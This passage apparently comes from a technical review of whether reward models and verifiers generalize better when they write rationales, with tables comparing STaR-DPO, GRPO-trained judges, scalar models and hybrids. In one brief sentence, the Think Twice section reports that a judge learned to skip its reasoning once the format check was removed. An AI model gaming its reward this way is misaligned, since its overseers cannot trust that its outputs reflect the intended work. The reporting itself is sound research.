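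Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, asked whether the computation spent on rationales would do more good if it went into extra solutions. They used one model both to solve and to verify, and measured the cost of S solutions with V rationales each as

C = S · (1 + λV),

where λ is now the length of a rationale relative to a solution. Their alternative was self-consistency, which needs no verifier and costs just S. For their fine-tuned verifiers λ was 2, so with 32 rationales every solution cost 65 times as much as an unchecked one.

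Their main verifier was Llama-3.1-8B, trained on MATH problems with rationales from GPT-4o, a stronger model that could see the correct solutions. On other MATH problems, the verifier matched self-consistency with a quarter as many solutions when it wrote 32 rationales per solution, but by the formula that still takes about 16 times the computation. Across the numbers of rationales they tried, it needed 8 times the computation to match self-consistency and 128 times to improve on self-consistency's best result by 3.8 percent. The improvement was largest on the hardest level of MATH, at up to 30 percent relative.

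The same verifier was then tested on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which are considerably harder than its training data. It needed 16 times the computation to match the best result of self-consistency, and with 256 times the computation it almost doubled that result. Self-consistency fails when the most common answer is wrong, which happens more often on hard problems, but a verifier can still pick out a correct answer that appears only once or twice. However, the 2024 AIME had only 30 problems, and an 8-billion-parameter model solves few of them, so doubling its score may mean solving only a few more problems.

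Singhi and colleagues also found that fine-tuned verifiers could match the accuracy of ones that weren't fine-tuned with up to 16 times less computation. QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, showed the same general pattern without being fine-tuned as a verifier. On AIME 2025 problems, it needed 4 times the computation to match self-consistency, and 16 times to gain 2.5 percent.

As the budget C increased, the best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of rationales per solution as C^0.39. A budget ten times larger therefore works best with about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many rationales for each. Counting the "Yes" verdicts also worked well, so the exact probabilities in the averaging formula seem to matter less than having several rationales.

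A verifier is most useful on problems that the solver usually gets wrong, so it matters whether a model can check work it couldn't have done itself. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to very hard mathematics problems and then judged their own steps. According to human annotators, all three judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had written correctly. Exceeding that share is easier than it sounds, because a model could match it by approving every step. The result still suggests that models have some ability to check solutions to problems they can't solve, but it doesn't isolate the effect of writing rationales.

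Singhi and colleagues' comparison did not include a scalar verifier. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues found that scalar verifiers combined with self-consistency could match or outperform reasoning verifiers given the same amount of computation. This is compatible with the reasoning verifier's lead on MATH in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, where the verifiers judged the same solutions regardless of how much computation each used. A user with a fixed amount of computation may do better to generate more solutions and score them with a scalar verifier, even if a reasoning verifier would judge each one more accurately.

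## Preference judges trained on one dataset and tested on another

Zhang and colleagues could label their training solutions automatically because each mathematics problem had a known answer. A preference judge has to learn from pairs of answers in which one was preferred, often for reasons of taste. Mahan and colleagues are the main source for the claim that written reasoning helps such a judge on unfamiliar data. They report in their abstract that their reasoning judges outperformed Bradley-Terry models, the usual kind of scalar reward model, by "between 10-45%" on out-of-distribution tasks.

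All the judges started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general assistant made by Meta. One set trained on UltraFeedback, which has about 61,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, and another trained on UltraInteract, which covers mathematics, coding and logic. Each judge was then tested on held-out pairs from its own training dataset and on RewardBench, which served as the out-of-distribution test.

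### How each judge learned

The scalar model, the verdict-token judge and PairRM learned from the preference labels alone. PairRM is an existing design that, like the verdict-token judge, takes both answers as input together, but it generates no text.

The reasoning judges also needed rationales, which Mahan and colleagues obtained with STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), a 2022 method in which a model learns from its own successful reasoning. They split each dataset into three equal parts. The judge wrote rationales and verdicts for the first part, trained on the results, then repeated the process with the second and third parts.

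STaR-SFT uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT) only on rationales that led to the correct verdict, so the judge never learns to recognize a bad rationale.

STaR-DPO also uses the failures. For the same two answers, it pairs a rationale w that led to the correct verdict with a rationale l that led to the wrong one, and minimises

−log σ(β · log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β · log[π(l)/π₀(l)]).

Here π(w) is the probability that the judge writes w and its verdict, and π₀(w) is that probability under a fixed reference copy of the judge. β controls how strongly training keeps the judge close to that copy, and was 1 in this experiment. This is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which developers normally use to train assistants. Before training, the two ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. If the judge becomes twice as likely to write w and half as likely to write l, the loss falls to 0.223.

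Another version of the judge is trained on rationales that a model wrote after being told which answer had won. It uses the same loss as STaR-SFT, but every pair in the dataset gets a rationale for the correct verdict, including pairs the judge would have got wrong. Mahan and colleagues call this version the rationalizer, though "answer-known judge" is a plainer name.

### After training on general instructions

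The table shows the percent accuracy of the untrained model and of judges trained on UltraFeedback. Judges that write rationales take a majority vote over 32 rationales.

| Judge | UltraFeedback | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with rationales | 67.8 | 77.8 |
| Verdict-token | 73–74 | 78.9 |
| STaR-SFT | 67.4 | 77.1 |
| STaR-DPO | 73.9 | 81.9 |
| Answer-known | 73.2 | 69.5 |

On UltraFeedback, the scalar model and PairRM also scored around 73 to 74 percent, so rationales gave no advantage on familiar data. On RewardBench, the verdict-token judge beat both. It was trained on the same labels and wrote no reasoning, so the improvement came from its format. PairRM also sees the two answers side by side, so its lower score suggests that seeing both wasn't the main reason for the improvement. The verdict-token judge may have kept more of what the model learned in pretraining because it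 kept the layer that predicts words.

On RewardBench, STaR-DPO led the verdict-token judge by 3.0 points. Most of this lead came from safety prompts, where STaR-DPO scored 91.0 percent and PairRM, the best model without rationales, scored 81.8 percent. Safety makes up about a quarter of RewardBench, so a lead of at least 9.2 points there adds about 2.3 points or more to the overall lead. The verdict-token judge did about as well as STaR-DPO in chat, harder chat and reasoning. If rationales helped by breaking a judgement into steps, the lead should have been largest in reasoning. One possible explanation for the safety lead is that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already learned from Meta's training which requests to refuse, and used this knowledge more readily when it wrote out its reasons.

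The two judges also differ in their training loss. The verdict-token judge learned by supervised fine-tuning, so its closest counterpart is STaR-SFT, which learned the same way. STaR-SFT scored lower than the verdict-token judge on both datasets and was hardly better than the untrained judge anywhere. This isn't very surprising, because it trained on text that the untrained judge was already likely to write. Some of the rationales kept for training must also have been bad ones that reached the right verdict by chance.

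Two of the same researchers later found, with a different model, that judges improved much more when training also pushed them away from reasoning that led to wrong verdicts. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained judges of creative writing on pairs of stories labelled by a larger judge. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters agreed with those labels 60.0 percent of the time before training and 60.7 percent after STaR. Agreement was 64.7 percent after training the model to imitate the rationales of a 32-billion-parameter model. It reached 83.2 percent with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several rationales for each pair and favours those with correct verdicts over those without. These scores are all in-distribution, but they fit the difference between STaR-SFT and STaR-DPO.

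It's therefore hard to say how much of STaR-DPO's lead comes from writing rationales and how much from learning from mistakes. A verdict-token judge trained with a DPO loss would have been a useful control for Mahan and colleagues. Raychev and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their own work, since they trained their reasoning judges with GRPO and their verdict-only judges with supervised fine-tuning. They describe this as a comparison of two practical training pipelines.

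### One rationale instead of 32

The 3.0-point lead also depends on voting. Mahan and colleagues report that 32 votes added 3.8 points on RewardBench for judges trained on UltraFeedback. Subtracting that gain from 81.9 percent leaves 78.1, slightly below the verdict-token judge's 78.9. Their appendix lists the scores after each round of STaR-DPO.

| Round | One rationale | 32 votes | Gain from voting | One rationale minus verdict-token judge |
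|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.3 | 81.3 | 3.0 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 78.5 | 81.9 | 3.5 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 79.2 | 82.6 | 3.4 | +0.3 |

The gains here are a little smaller than 3.8, and the 81.9 percent in the main results matches the second round rather than the last, but neither discrepancy matters much. With one rationale, STaR-DPO and the verdict-token judge are practically tied, since a score on 2,985 prompts has a standard error of about 0.7 points.

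This comparison slightly disadvantages the reasoning judge. Mahan and colleagues sampled its rationales at a temperature of 1.0, so it sometimes wrote unlikely text and sometimes reached a verdict it would usually have rejected. Random sampling hardly affected the verdict-token judge, because a vote over 32 samples of a single token nearly always returns the most probable token. The reasoning judge might have scored above 79.2 percent with a single rationale generated without random sampling.

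Writing rationales also lets a judge benefit from voting. A verdict-token judge computes the same probabilities every time for the same input, so running it again adds nothing. But a user who generates only one rationale shouldn't expect the 3.0-point improvement. A fairer test of the reasoning itself would give the verdict-token judge comparable compute, for example by training several copies and combining their votes.

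Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, trained Llama-3 models to write a critique of each answer and then give it a numerical score. These models beat ordinary scalar models on RewardBench by 4.65 points with 8 billion parameters and by 5.84 points with 70 billion. Averaging scores over several critiques added at most 0.7 points, and only on reasoning prompts, so a single critique produced nearly all of the improvement.

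Ankner and colleagues used a different baseline, which may explain why their result seems to contradict the tie above. They compared their models with scalar ones and had no verdict-only control. Their models also kept the text-generating layer and continued training on text generation, which might have protected what they learned in pretraining. The format may therefore have produced some of the 4.65 points, as it did for the verdict-token judge.

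### After training on mathematics, code and logic

The results from models trained on UltraInteract support rationales much more strongly. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, the models that wrote no rationales were about 94 percent accurate, compared with 90.2 percent for STaR-DPO and 68.8 percent for the untrained judge. But Mahan and colleagues report that STaR-DPO did best on the 1,431 reasoning prompts in RewardBench, with 87.2 percent, compared with 76.6 percent for the untrained judge and 70.8 percent for the verdict-token judge. The scalar model did worse than random guessing on these prompts.

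On the reasoning prompts, STaR-DPO leads the verdict-token judge by 16.4 points, which is too much for voting alone to explain. Across all of RewardBench, using 32 votes raised STaR-DPO's score from 74.4 to 79.2 percent, a gain of 4.8 points. Even if voting helped twice as much on the reasoning prompts, STaR-DPO would still lead by nearly 7 points with a single rationale. The training loss could explain some of that remaining lead.

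The shift was fairly narrow, from one collection of reasoning problems to another. A judge that learned to check steps in mathematics and code during training could use the same checks on RewardBench. Written steps should help most in this situation. The verdict-token judge learned its training set better than STaR-DPO did but transferred less of what it learned to RewardBench, which would be expected if it had relied partly on features specific to UltraInteract.

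RewardBench's other sections, which cover chat and safety, were further from the training data. The untrained judge scored highest on them, with 78.0 percent. STaR-DPO scored 75.0 percent, so training on mathematics and code had lowered its score by 3 percentage points. The scores of the scalar model, PairRM and the verdict-token judge fell further. On these results, a user who needs a judge for general conversation and has only mathematics data would do better to use the untrained judge.

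STaR-DPO may have held up because its training tended to preserve the original assistant's abilities, with reasoning at test time playing little part. Its loss penalises the judge for moving far from the reference copy, and it trained on text from its own distribution, both of which would tend to have this effect. The other models had to learn a new kind of output, and the scalar model also had to learn a new layer. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by comparing judges that had moved equally far from the original model.

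The scalar model scored clearly below the 50 percent or so expected of a model that had learned nothing useful, which makes it an easy baseline to beat. A score that low means it was using a feature that went with better answers in UltraInteract but worse ones in RewardBench. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) also reports that scalar reward models trained on 5,000 examples often scored below chance on RewardBench's chat section. More data might have fixed the problem there, but UltraInteract is far larger, so a shortage of examples is a less likely cause here.

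### Rationales written with the answer known

The answer-known judge also wrote a rationale before every verdict, yet it was the worst of the trained reasoning judges outside its training data, so writing a rationale isn't enough to make a judge robust. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 73.2 percent on familiar pairs, close to STaR-DPO, but 69.5 percent on RewardBench, more than 8 points below the untrained judge. After training on UltraInteract, it scored 90.8 percent on familiar pairs, slightly above STaR-DPO, but 58.2 percent on RewardBench. Its RewardBench score fell in every round of training on both datasets.

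Mahan and colleagues suggest that the rationales were "off-policy", meaning the judge would have been unlikely to write them itself. A model that has been told the winner can argue for it from the first sentence and mention details it would otherwise have overlooked. The judge learns to imitate such rationales on familiar inputs, but on new inputs it writes different ones, and it has had little practice in reaching a verdict from those.

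Ankner and colleagues first trained judges to write critiques by imitating those of a much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, on the training answers. They then trained some judges to score answers using the larger model's critiques, and others using critiques the judges had written themselves. At test time, every judge scored answers using its own critiques. The judges trained to score from the larger model's critiques were considerably less accurate on RewardBench. When they chose among 16 answers, the win rate of the chosen answers was 3.31 points lower for the smaller judge and 1.56 points lower for the larger one. Training on self-written critiques had improved on ordinary scalar models by only 1.84 and 0.89 points, so the judges trained on the larger model's critiques would have done worse than scalar models, which write no critiques.

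In another experiment, Mahan and colleagues trained a STaR-SFT judge on a stronger model's rationales in the first round and on its own rationales in later rounds. If off-policy rationales are the problem, the judge should start badly and then recover. The table shows its RewardBench accuracy after each round of training on UltraFeedback, with the answer-known judge for comparison.

| Source of rationales | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
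|---|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | 77.3 | 77.6 | 77.1 |
| GPT-4, then the judge itself | 69.6 | 75.6 | 78.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, then the judge itself | 77.1 | 68.8 | 63.4 |
| Written with the answer known | 75.8 | 71.9 | 69.5 |

GPT-4's rationales produced the expected pattern. A judge trained entirely on them scored 70.5 percent, and the judge that switched to its own rationales recovered to 78.3 percent. However, GPT-4's rationales had also lowered accuracy on familiar inputs, to 62.9 percent on UltraFeedback after the first round. The answer-known judge did not have this problem.

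The rationales from Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model from the judge's own family, had the opposite effect. They did no harm in the first round, when the judge trained on the larger model's text, but accuracy fell by nearly 14 points over the next two rounds, when it trained on its own. The paper describes this only as "somewhat worse generalization", and the off-policy hypothesis doesn't explain the drop. Perhaps the judge picked up habits from the larger model that it couldn't imitate well, then reinforced them by training on its own attempts.

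The learning rate is a simpler explanation for the answer-known judge's results. It was 2×10⁻⁵, 20 times the 10⁻⁶ used for STaR-SFT, STaR-DPO, the scalar model and the verdict-token judge. The higher rate changes a model's weights much more and can easily make it forget what it knew while it still fits the training data very well, which is the combination Mahan and colleagues observed. Without a run of this judge at the lower rate, their comparison can't establish that the rationales were to blame.

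Knowing the verdict in advance could also do harm in itself. In the training text, the rationale follows from the verdict, so the judge may learn to guess a winner at once and then argue for it. The rationale would then have no effect on the verdict, and the judge would in practice be a verdict-token judge. The voting results after training on UltraInteract fit this. For the answer-known judge, 32 votes added only 0.4 points on familiar pairs and nothing on RewardBench, as would happen if every rationale for an input ended in the same verdict. After training on UltraFeedback, though, voting still added about 2 points on each test.

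Zhang and colleagues also trained on another model's rationales, and their verifiers did well on harder mathematics. But Gemini, which wrote those rationales, had seen a reference solution and still had to work out whether the solution it was judging was correct. Training on another model's text may therefore be safe when the text shows how to reach a verdict. However, training on GPT-4's rationales, which also showed this, gave poor results, so the question remains open.

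### What prompting alone achieved

The largest improvement from writing rationales required no training at all. When Mahan and colleagues asked the untrained Llama model for a bare verdict, it scored 52.25 percent on UltraFeedback and 60.60 percent on RewardBench. When they asked it to compare the answers first, it scored 67.75 and 75.18 percent. (They give the same judge 77.8 percent elsewhere, and the lower figure may be for a single rationale.)

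The gain of almost 15 points on RewardBench is weaker evidence for reasoning than it appears, because a score of 52.25 percent is barely better than guessing between two answers. The model may have been bad at judging in one token, which assistants are rarely asked to do. Training on bare verdicts, without any rationale, raised its RewardBench score from 60.60 to 78.9 percent and cut its errors by nearly half.

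The size of the gain from reasoning also depends on how the experimenter extracts the judge's verdict. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) took verdicts from untrained judges in two ways, using either the judge's top choice or the average of all possible judgements, weighted by their probabilities. If a judge's most likely score for each of two answers is 4 out of 5, the top choices tie, but averages of 4.1 and 3.7 still separate the answers. In 30 of 40 comparisons that used averaging, judges were more accurate without written reasoning than with it. One reason could be that a judge puts nearly all its probability on one verdict after writing an argument for it, so the probabilities add little information to the top choice.

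### Where "10 to 45 percent" comes from

The percentages in the abstract are relative. For example, the trained reasoning judge beats the untrained one by 9 to 31 percent in-distribution, where the 31 percent is the 21.4-point difference between scores of 90.2 and 68.8, divided by the lower score. The out-of-distribution range is 2 to 6 percent, which matches RewardBench scores of 79.2 and 82.6 for STaR-DPO and 77.8 for the untrained judge.

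If the reported 10 to 45 percent improvement over Bradley-Terry models is also relative, the Bradley-Terry model would have scored about 75 percent on RewardBench after training on UltraFeedback (82.6/1.10) and about 55 percent after training on UltraInteract (79.2/1.45). The leads over it would be about 7.5 and 25 percentage points. These are estimates because Mahan and colleagues plot the Bradley-Terry model's RewardBench scores but don't give the exact numbers.

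Almost all of the 7.5-point gain for UltraFeedback, the lower end of the headline range, comes from format and voting. In a rough breakdown based on the other results, moving from the scalar model to the verdict-token judge adds 3.8 points, adding one rationale and changing the training loss together add 0.3, and voting over 32 rationales adds the remaining 3.4.

The upper end of the range is high largely because the scalar model did so badly. On the reasoning prompts, it scored below 50 percent and the verdict-token judge scored 70.8 percent, so switching from a scalar score to a verdict token added more than 20 points without any written reasoning. STaR-DPO scored a further 16.4 points higher, which is the best evidence in the paper that learning to reason carries over to new data. That result comes from one base model, one training set and one section of one benchmark, in the same fields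 that the judge had trained on.

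## Judges trained to reason at length, compared with scalar models given more data

Mahan and colleagues' judges learned from their own rationales in three rounds. Since 2025, many developers of reasoning judges have instead used reinforcement learning, which lets a judge try several rationales on every training pair. Some of these judges write thousands of tokens before giving a verdict. Over the same period, developers of scalar models collected far more preference labels. Both approaches are meant to make an evaluator more reliable on unfamiliar inputs, and the results suggest that each can provide some of the same improvement as the other.

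### Rewarding a judge for its verdicts

The usual algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which Raychev and colleagues used for their judges of creative writing. A verdict that matches the label earns a reward r of 1, and any other verdict earns 0. Each rationale in the group sampled for a training pair then gets an "advantage":

A = (r − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group).

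Training makes every token of a rationale more likely if the rationale's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A limit on the size of each update and a KL penalty keep the judge from changing too fast.

*Think-RM* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses groups of eight rationales. If six of the eight reach the right verdict, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.46, so the six correct rationales each get an advantage of +0.54 and the two failures each get −1.62. If only two are correct, they each get +1.62 and the six failures each get −0.54. If all eight reach the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from that pair.

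The reward depends only on the verdict, so GRPO, like STaR, reinforces bad rationales that reach the right verdict by luck. It works only if, over many pairs, good rationales lead to the right verdict more often than bad ones. The reward also doesn't specifically encourage the judge to write a rationale. In *Think Twice*, Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave their judge a reward of 0 for a right verdict, −10 for a wrong one and −100 for output that broke the required format. When they removed the format check, the judge learned to skip the reasoning and write only its answer.

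### Long reasoning against sixteen short rationales

Hong and colleagues asked whether one long piece of reasoning is better than a vote over many short ones. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model that Mahan and colleagues used, and from HelpSteer2-Preference, about 10,000 pairs of answers that people had compared.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct doesn't normally reason at length, so Hong and colleagues began its training with a warm-up stage. They had QwQ-32B, the larger reasoning model, judge each pair ten times, and dropped the pairs on which it never agreed with the human label. This left about 6,000 pairs. For each one, they fine-tuned the Llama model on QwQ-32B's longest piece of reasoning that reached the right verdict, and then they trained the model with GRPO.

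The resulting judge often revises its assessment as it writes. In one example, it compares two recipes for an Indonesian tofu dish and at first favors the second because the first is cut off. It then writes that the dish needs kecap manis, a sweet soy sauce that only the first recipe includes, and reconsiders.

Hong and colleagues trained a scalar model and two short-rationale judges on the same pairs. One judge learned from explanations written by the human annotators, and the other from explanations QwQ-32B gave after it finished reasoning. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the average number of tokens written per judgement on RM-Bench.

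| Evaluator | HelpSteer2 (familiar) | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 75.6 | 71.9 | 78.1 | 68.3 | none |
| Short human rationales, 16 votes | 80.1 | 72.2 | 81.8 | 68.1 | 1,535 |
| Short QwQ rationales, 16 votes | 77.6 | 72.2 | 79.3 | 68.6 | 6,341 |
| Long reasoning, warm-up only | 74.9 | 71.5 | 85.4 | 75.2 | 3,229 |
| Long reasoning, warm-up and GRPO | 81.5 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 75.1 | 1,799 |

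Hong and colleagues report improvements over the short-rationale judges of up to 5 percent on RewardBench and 8 percent on RM-Bench, even when those judges had 16 votes. Based on their own scores, the RM-Bench lead is about 7 points.

Extra computation can't be the whole explanation, because the judge with short QwQ rationales wrote more than three times as much text and did worse. QwQ-32B's greater skill can't be the whole explanation either, since both judges learned from it. Apart from their length, the long rationales differed in that they recorded the work of reaching a verdict, while the short ones explained a verdict the writer had already reached, much like the rationales of Mahan and colleagues' answer-known judge.

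GRPO raised accuracy by 6.7 points on familiar pairs but by much less on unfamiliar inputs: 1.8 points on HelpSteer3, 0.9 on RewardBench and none on RM-Bench. Nearly all of the improvement on RewardBench and RM-Bench came from the warm-up, in which the judge learned to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. GRPO's main benefit on RM-Bench was to cut the judge's token use by 44 percent at the same accuracy.

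The lead also depended on what the test measured. On HelpSteer3, which contains newer and harder pairs that people had compared, the long-reasoning judge was only 1.4 points ahead of the scalar model. On RM-Bench, where one answer contains a planted error, its lead was 12.8 points in mathematics but 0.8 in code. The judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, may not be good enough at code to find the errors, however long it reasons.

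Training on QwQ-32B's longest correct reasoning worked better than training on its shortest, but longer reasoning doesn't always help. Jiao and colleagues use a judge that first picks a few criteria and notes possible problems, then rereads the answers with those in mind. They found that a third or fourth pass lowered accuracy, and they suspect that the judge had begun to find errors that weren't there.

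### The same labels with a different base model

Six thousand pairs are very few for a scalar model, so Hong and colleagues' comparison may understate what scalar models can do. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses more than 40,000 comparisons covering general questions, science, code and 13 languages other than English. At least three people judged each comparison. The Nvidia team trained both scalar models and reasoning judges on these labels.

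The scalar models started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Wang and colleagues tried and failed to train a reasoning judge from the same model with reinforcement learning, then succeeded with Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, a related model that had already been trained to reason.

The best reasoning judges scored 84.2 percent on RM-Bench and 75.1 percent on JudgeBench with a single rationale, compared with 82.4 and 73.7 percent for the best scalar models. Averaging the scores from 32 rationales raised the reasoning judges to 85.5 and 78.6 percent. These are the best scores from several training sets, so the next table compares models trained on the same labels, with one rationale per judgement.

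| Training data | RM-Bench, scalar | RM-Bench, reasoning | JudgeBench, scalar | JudgeBench, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of HelpSteer3 | 78.5 | 82.7 | 68.9 | 75.1 |
| English parts only | 79.9 | 82.8 | 73.7 | 73.4 |
| Other languages only | 82.4 | 84.2 | 69.4 | 72.3 |
| HelpSteer2 | 77.3 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 72.0 |

The reasoning judge was ahead in seven of the eight comparisons. JudgeBench has 350 pairs, which gives each score a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the 6.2-point lead in the first row is the only JudgeBench lead that clearly stands out from sampling noise.

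With all of HelpSteer3 as training data, the reasoning judge scored 8.7 points higher than the scalar model on the mathematics part of RM-Bench and 8.9 points higher on code. The two were almost equal on chat, and the reasoning judge was slightly worse on safety. This pattern would fit if rationales help by breaking a judgement into checks. But a model trained to reason has usually practised a lot of mathematics and code, and might have judged both well even as a scalar model. Wang and colleagues changed the base model and the method together, so we can't tell from their scores which explanation is right.

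The reasoning judge was also less sensitive to the choice of training data. Across the four sets, its RM-Bench score varied by 2.5 points, compared with 5.1 for the scalar model. Again, this could be an effect of reasoning or of Nemotron's earlier training.

### One model, with and without a rationale

Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the verdicts one judge gives in its first token with those it gives after writing a rationale. Of the judge's training pairs, 73 percent were chat and the rest were mathematics and code. The table shows the percent accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter version on parts of two benchmarks.

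| Test material | Verdict first | Verdict after rationale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, chat | 82.7 | 83.9 | +1.2 |
| RM-Bench, safety | 93.1 | 94.5 | +1.4 |
| RM-Bench, code | 64.9 | 75.8 | +10.9 |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 75.7 | 89.4 | +13.7 |
| JudgeBench, knowledge | 62.6 | 61.9 | −0.7 |
| JudgeBench, mathematics | 78.4 | 82.1 | +3.7 |
| JudgeBench, coding | 67.9 | 81.0 | +13.1 |
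| JudgeBench, logical reasoning | 58.6 | 77.6 | +19.0 |

The largest improvement is in logical reasoning, although none of the three training datasets was devoted to it. Writing out its reasoning seems to have let the judge use a skill from its base model in a field where it had few or no labels. Reasoning didn't help on knowledge questions, presumably because a judge that doesn't know a fact can't work it out by writing. The 4-billion-parameter version did 5.6 points worse on these questions when it reasoned. The RewardBench results fit this pattern less well, since the larger model gained more in chat (6.3 points) than in reasoning (5.7).

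On JudgeBench, reasoning corrected the first-token verdict in 25.7 percent of cases but replaced a right verdict with a wrong one in 18.1 percent. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, because Wu and colleagues sampled the rationales at random.

This is the cleanest comparison between judges with and without reasoning in this group of experiments, but the training favoured verdicts given after a rationale. Both stages, first-token training and then GRPO, improved those verdicts, whereas GRPO left the first-token verdicts almost unchanged. Wu and colleagues also trained a version with GRPO alone, so models with one stage of training each can be compared. Averaged over the three benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 80.6 percent with reasoning after GRPO alone, and 77.4 percent after first-token training alone. In this comparison, the reasoning judge's lead falls from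 6.6 points to 3.1.

With 4 billion parameters, the two models scored about the same on average. The reasoning version did better on RewardBench and RM-Bench, but scored only 55.1 percent on JudgeBench because it often failed to reach a verdict.

The first-token training may not have been the best possible either. Its loss was −log σ(p − q), where p is the probability of the right letter and q that of the wrong one. Since p − q can't exceed 1, a judge that is certain and correct still has a loss of 0.31. Training therefore keeps adjusting the judge on pairs it already gets right, instead of focusing on the pairs it gets wrong.

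### Where reasoning judges fall behind

Jiao and colleagues compared published reward models on three preference benchmarks, RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB. RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-7B, a reasoning judge with 7 billion parameters, averaged 73.9 percent, while Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar model with 8 billion, averaged 77.5 percent. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1 averaged 77.8 and 81.2 percent. Jiao and colleagues concluded that reasoning brings clear gains only beyond 14 billion parameters.

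Their own 8-billion-parameter judge is a counterexample, averaging 82.6 percent. Size may matter less than whether the base model could already reason. The small RM-R1 judge started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant. Jiao and colleagues, like Wu and colleagues, started from Qwen3 models, which already have reasoning ability. The Llama model that Nvidia couldn't turn into a reasoning judge had 70 billion parameters.

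*Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure in smaller models. Applying GRPO directly to ordinary Qwen2.5 and Llama assistants with 3 to 8 billion parameters produced judges that did substantially worse than scalar models trained on the same preferences. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a judge that compared answers side by side scored 64.7 percent on helpfulness and harmlessness, 52.2 percent on instruction following and 53.7 percent on mathematics.

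Feng and colleagues blame the training objective. Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, which pulls hardest on badly ranked pairs, GRPO pushes equally hard on a pair that the judge gets right seven times out of eight and on one that it gets right once out of eight. Their alternative method, BTPO, restores the missing weight. The judge writes a rationale for each answer separately and then gives a probability that the answer is good, p₊ for the preferred answer and p₋ for the other. Training multiplies the update from each pair by

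p₋ / (p₊ + p₋).

If the judge gives the preferred answer 0.9 and the other 0.1, the weight is 0.1. If it gives them 0.3 and 0.6, the weight is 0.67.

With BTPO, the Qwen judge scored 70.4, 61.4 and 85.4 percent on the same three tests. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, BTPO beat the scalar model by 1.3 points on helpfulness and harmlessness, 2.7 on instruction following and 4.4 on mathematics. Without the weight, its mathematics score fell from 81.6 to 62.1 percent.

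Feng and colleagues conclude that treating preference learning as generic text generation under standard reinforcement learning "can harm generalization". They have little evidence for this on unfamiliar inputs, because their test pairs mostly come from the same datasets as the training pairs. The judges trained with GRPO had trouble with familiar material, which is a more basic failure than poor generalization.

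Formatting problems may also have lowered some scores. Feng and colleagues attribute most accuracies below 50 percent to badly formatted output, and they raised all such accuracies to 50. They also tested the published RM-R1 judge, which scored 55.0 percent on their mathematics pairs. Wu and colleagues report that the same judge scored 67.0 percent on the mathematics part of RM-Bench and 86.7 percent on RewardBench's reasoning prompts.

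RM-R1 had a warm-up stage before reinforcement learning, so a warm-up doesn't always make up for a weak base model. Still, most of these results fit the idea that GRPO improves reasoning a model can already do and seldom creates it. If the rationales are unrelated to the verdicts, about half of them earn the reward by chance, so the judge gets little information about which ones were good.

### Letting a scalar model read the rationale

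A reasoning judge that writes its scores as text can give two answers the same score despite a slight preference for one. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines a reasoning judge with a scalar model in LatentRM. One copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct writes criteria and an evaluation of each answer. Another copy, with a scalar output layer, reads the answers and the evaluation and produces the scores.

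The two copies train together. The scalar model learns to give a high probability to the correct ranking of the answers. The writer's reward is the logarithm of that probability, so it learns to write rationales that help the scalar model rank the answers correctly. A rationale that leads the scalar model to give the correct ranking a probability of 0.8 receives a reward of −0.22, while one that leads it to give 0.4 receives −0.92. With GRPO's simple reward, both might have received 1.

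Lee and colleagues measured performance with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the correct order minus the share in the wrong order. On held-out data from the training sources, the ordinary scalar model had a τ of 0.673, and the ordinary reasoning judge, which wrote its scores as text, had 0.588. Ignoring ties, these values mean that 84 and 79 percent of pairs were in the right order. The scalar model did better even though Lee and colleagues had removed the examples that simple features such as length could predict most easily.

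LatentRM reached a τ of 0.712, or about 86 percent. Another hybrid, whose writer was trained with a separate reward for its own written scores, reached 0.706. Nearly all of the improvement over the scalar model therefore came from adding a trained rationale to its input, and very little from training the two parts towards one goal. In mathematics, τ rose from 0.606 for the scalar model to 0.685 for LatentRM, but on safety it fell from 0.929 to 0.850.

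Lee and colleagues report that LatentRM also outperformed the scalar model, the reasoning judge and the other hybrid on out-of-distribution benchmarks. This suggests that a rationale can help on such data without the text-generating output that usually comes with it. But the rationale probably has to be good. When Feng and colleagues gave a scalar model rationales from an untrained 3-billion-parameter Llama, its accuracy rose by at most about one point.

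### What twenty million annotations can do

The strongest scalar models in Wu and colleagues' comparison come from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, whose models were trained on a thousand times as many examples as the team's own judge.

| Model built on Qwen3-8B | Training examples | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
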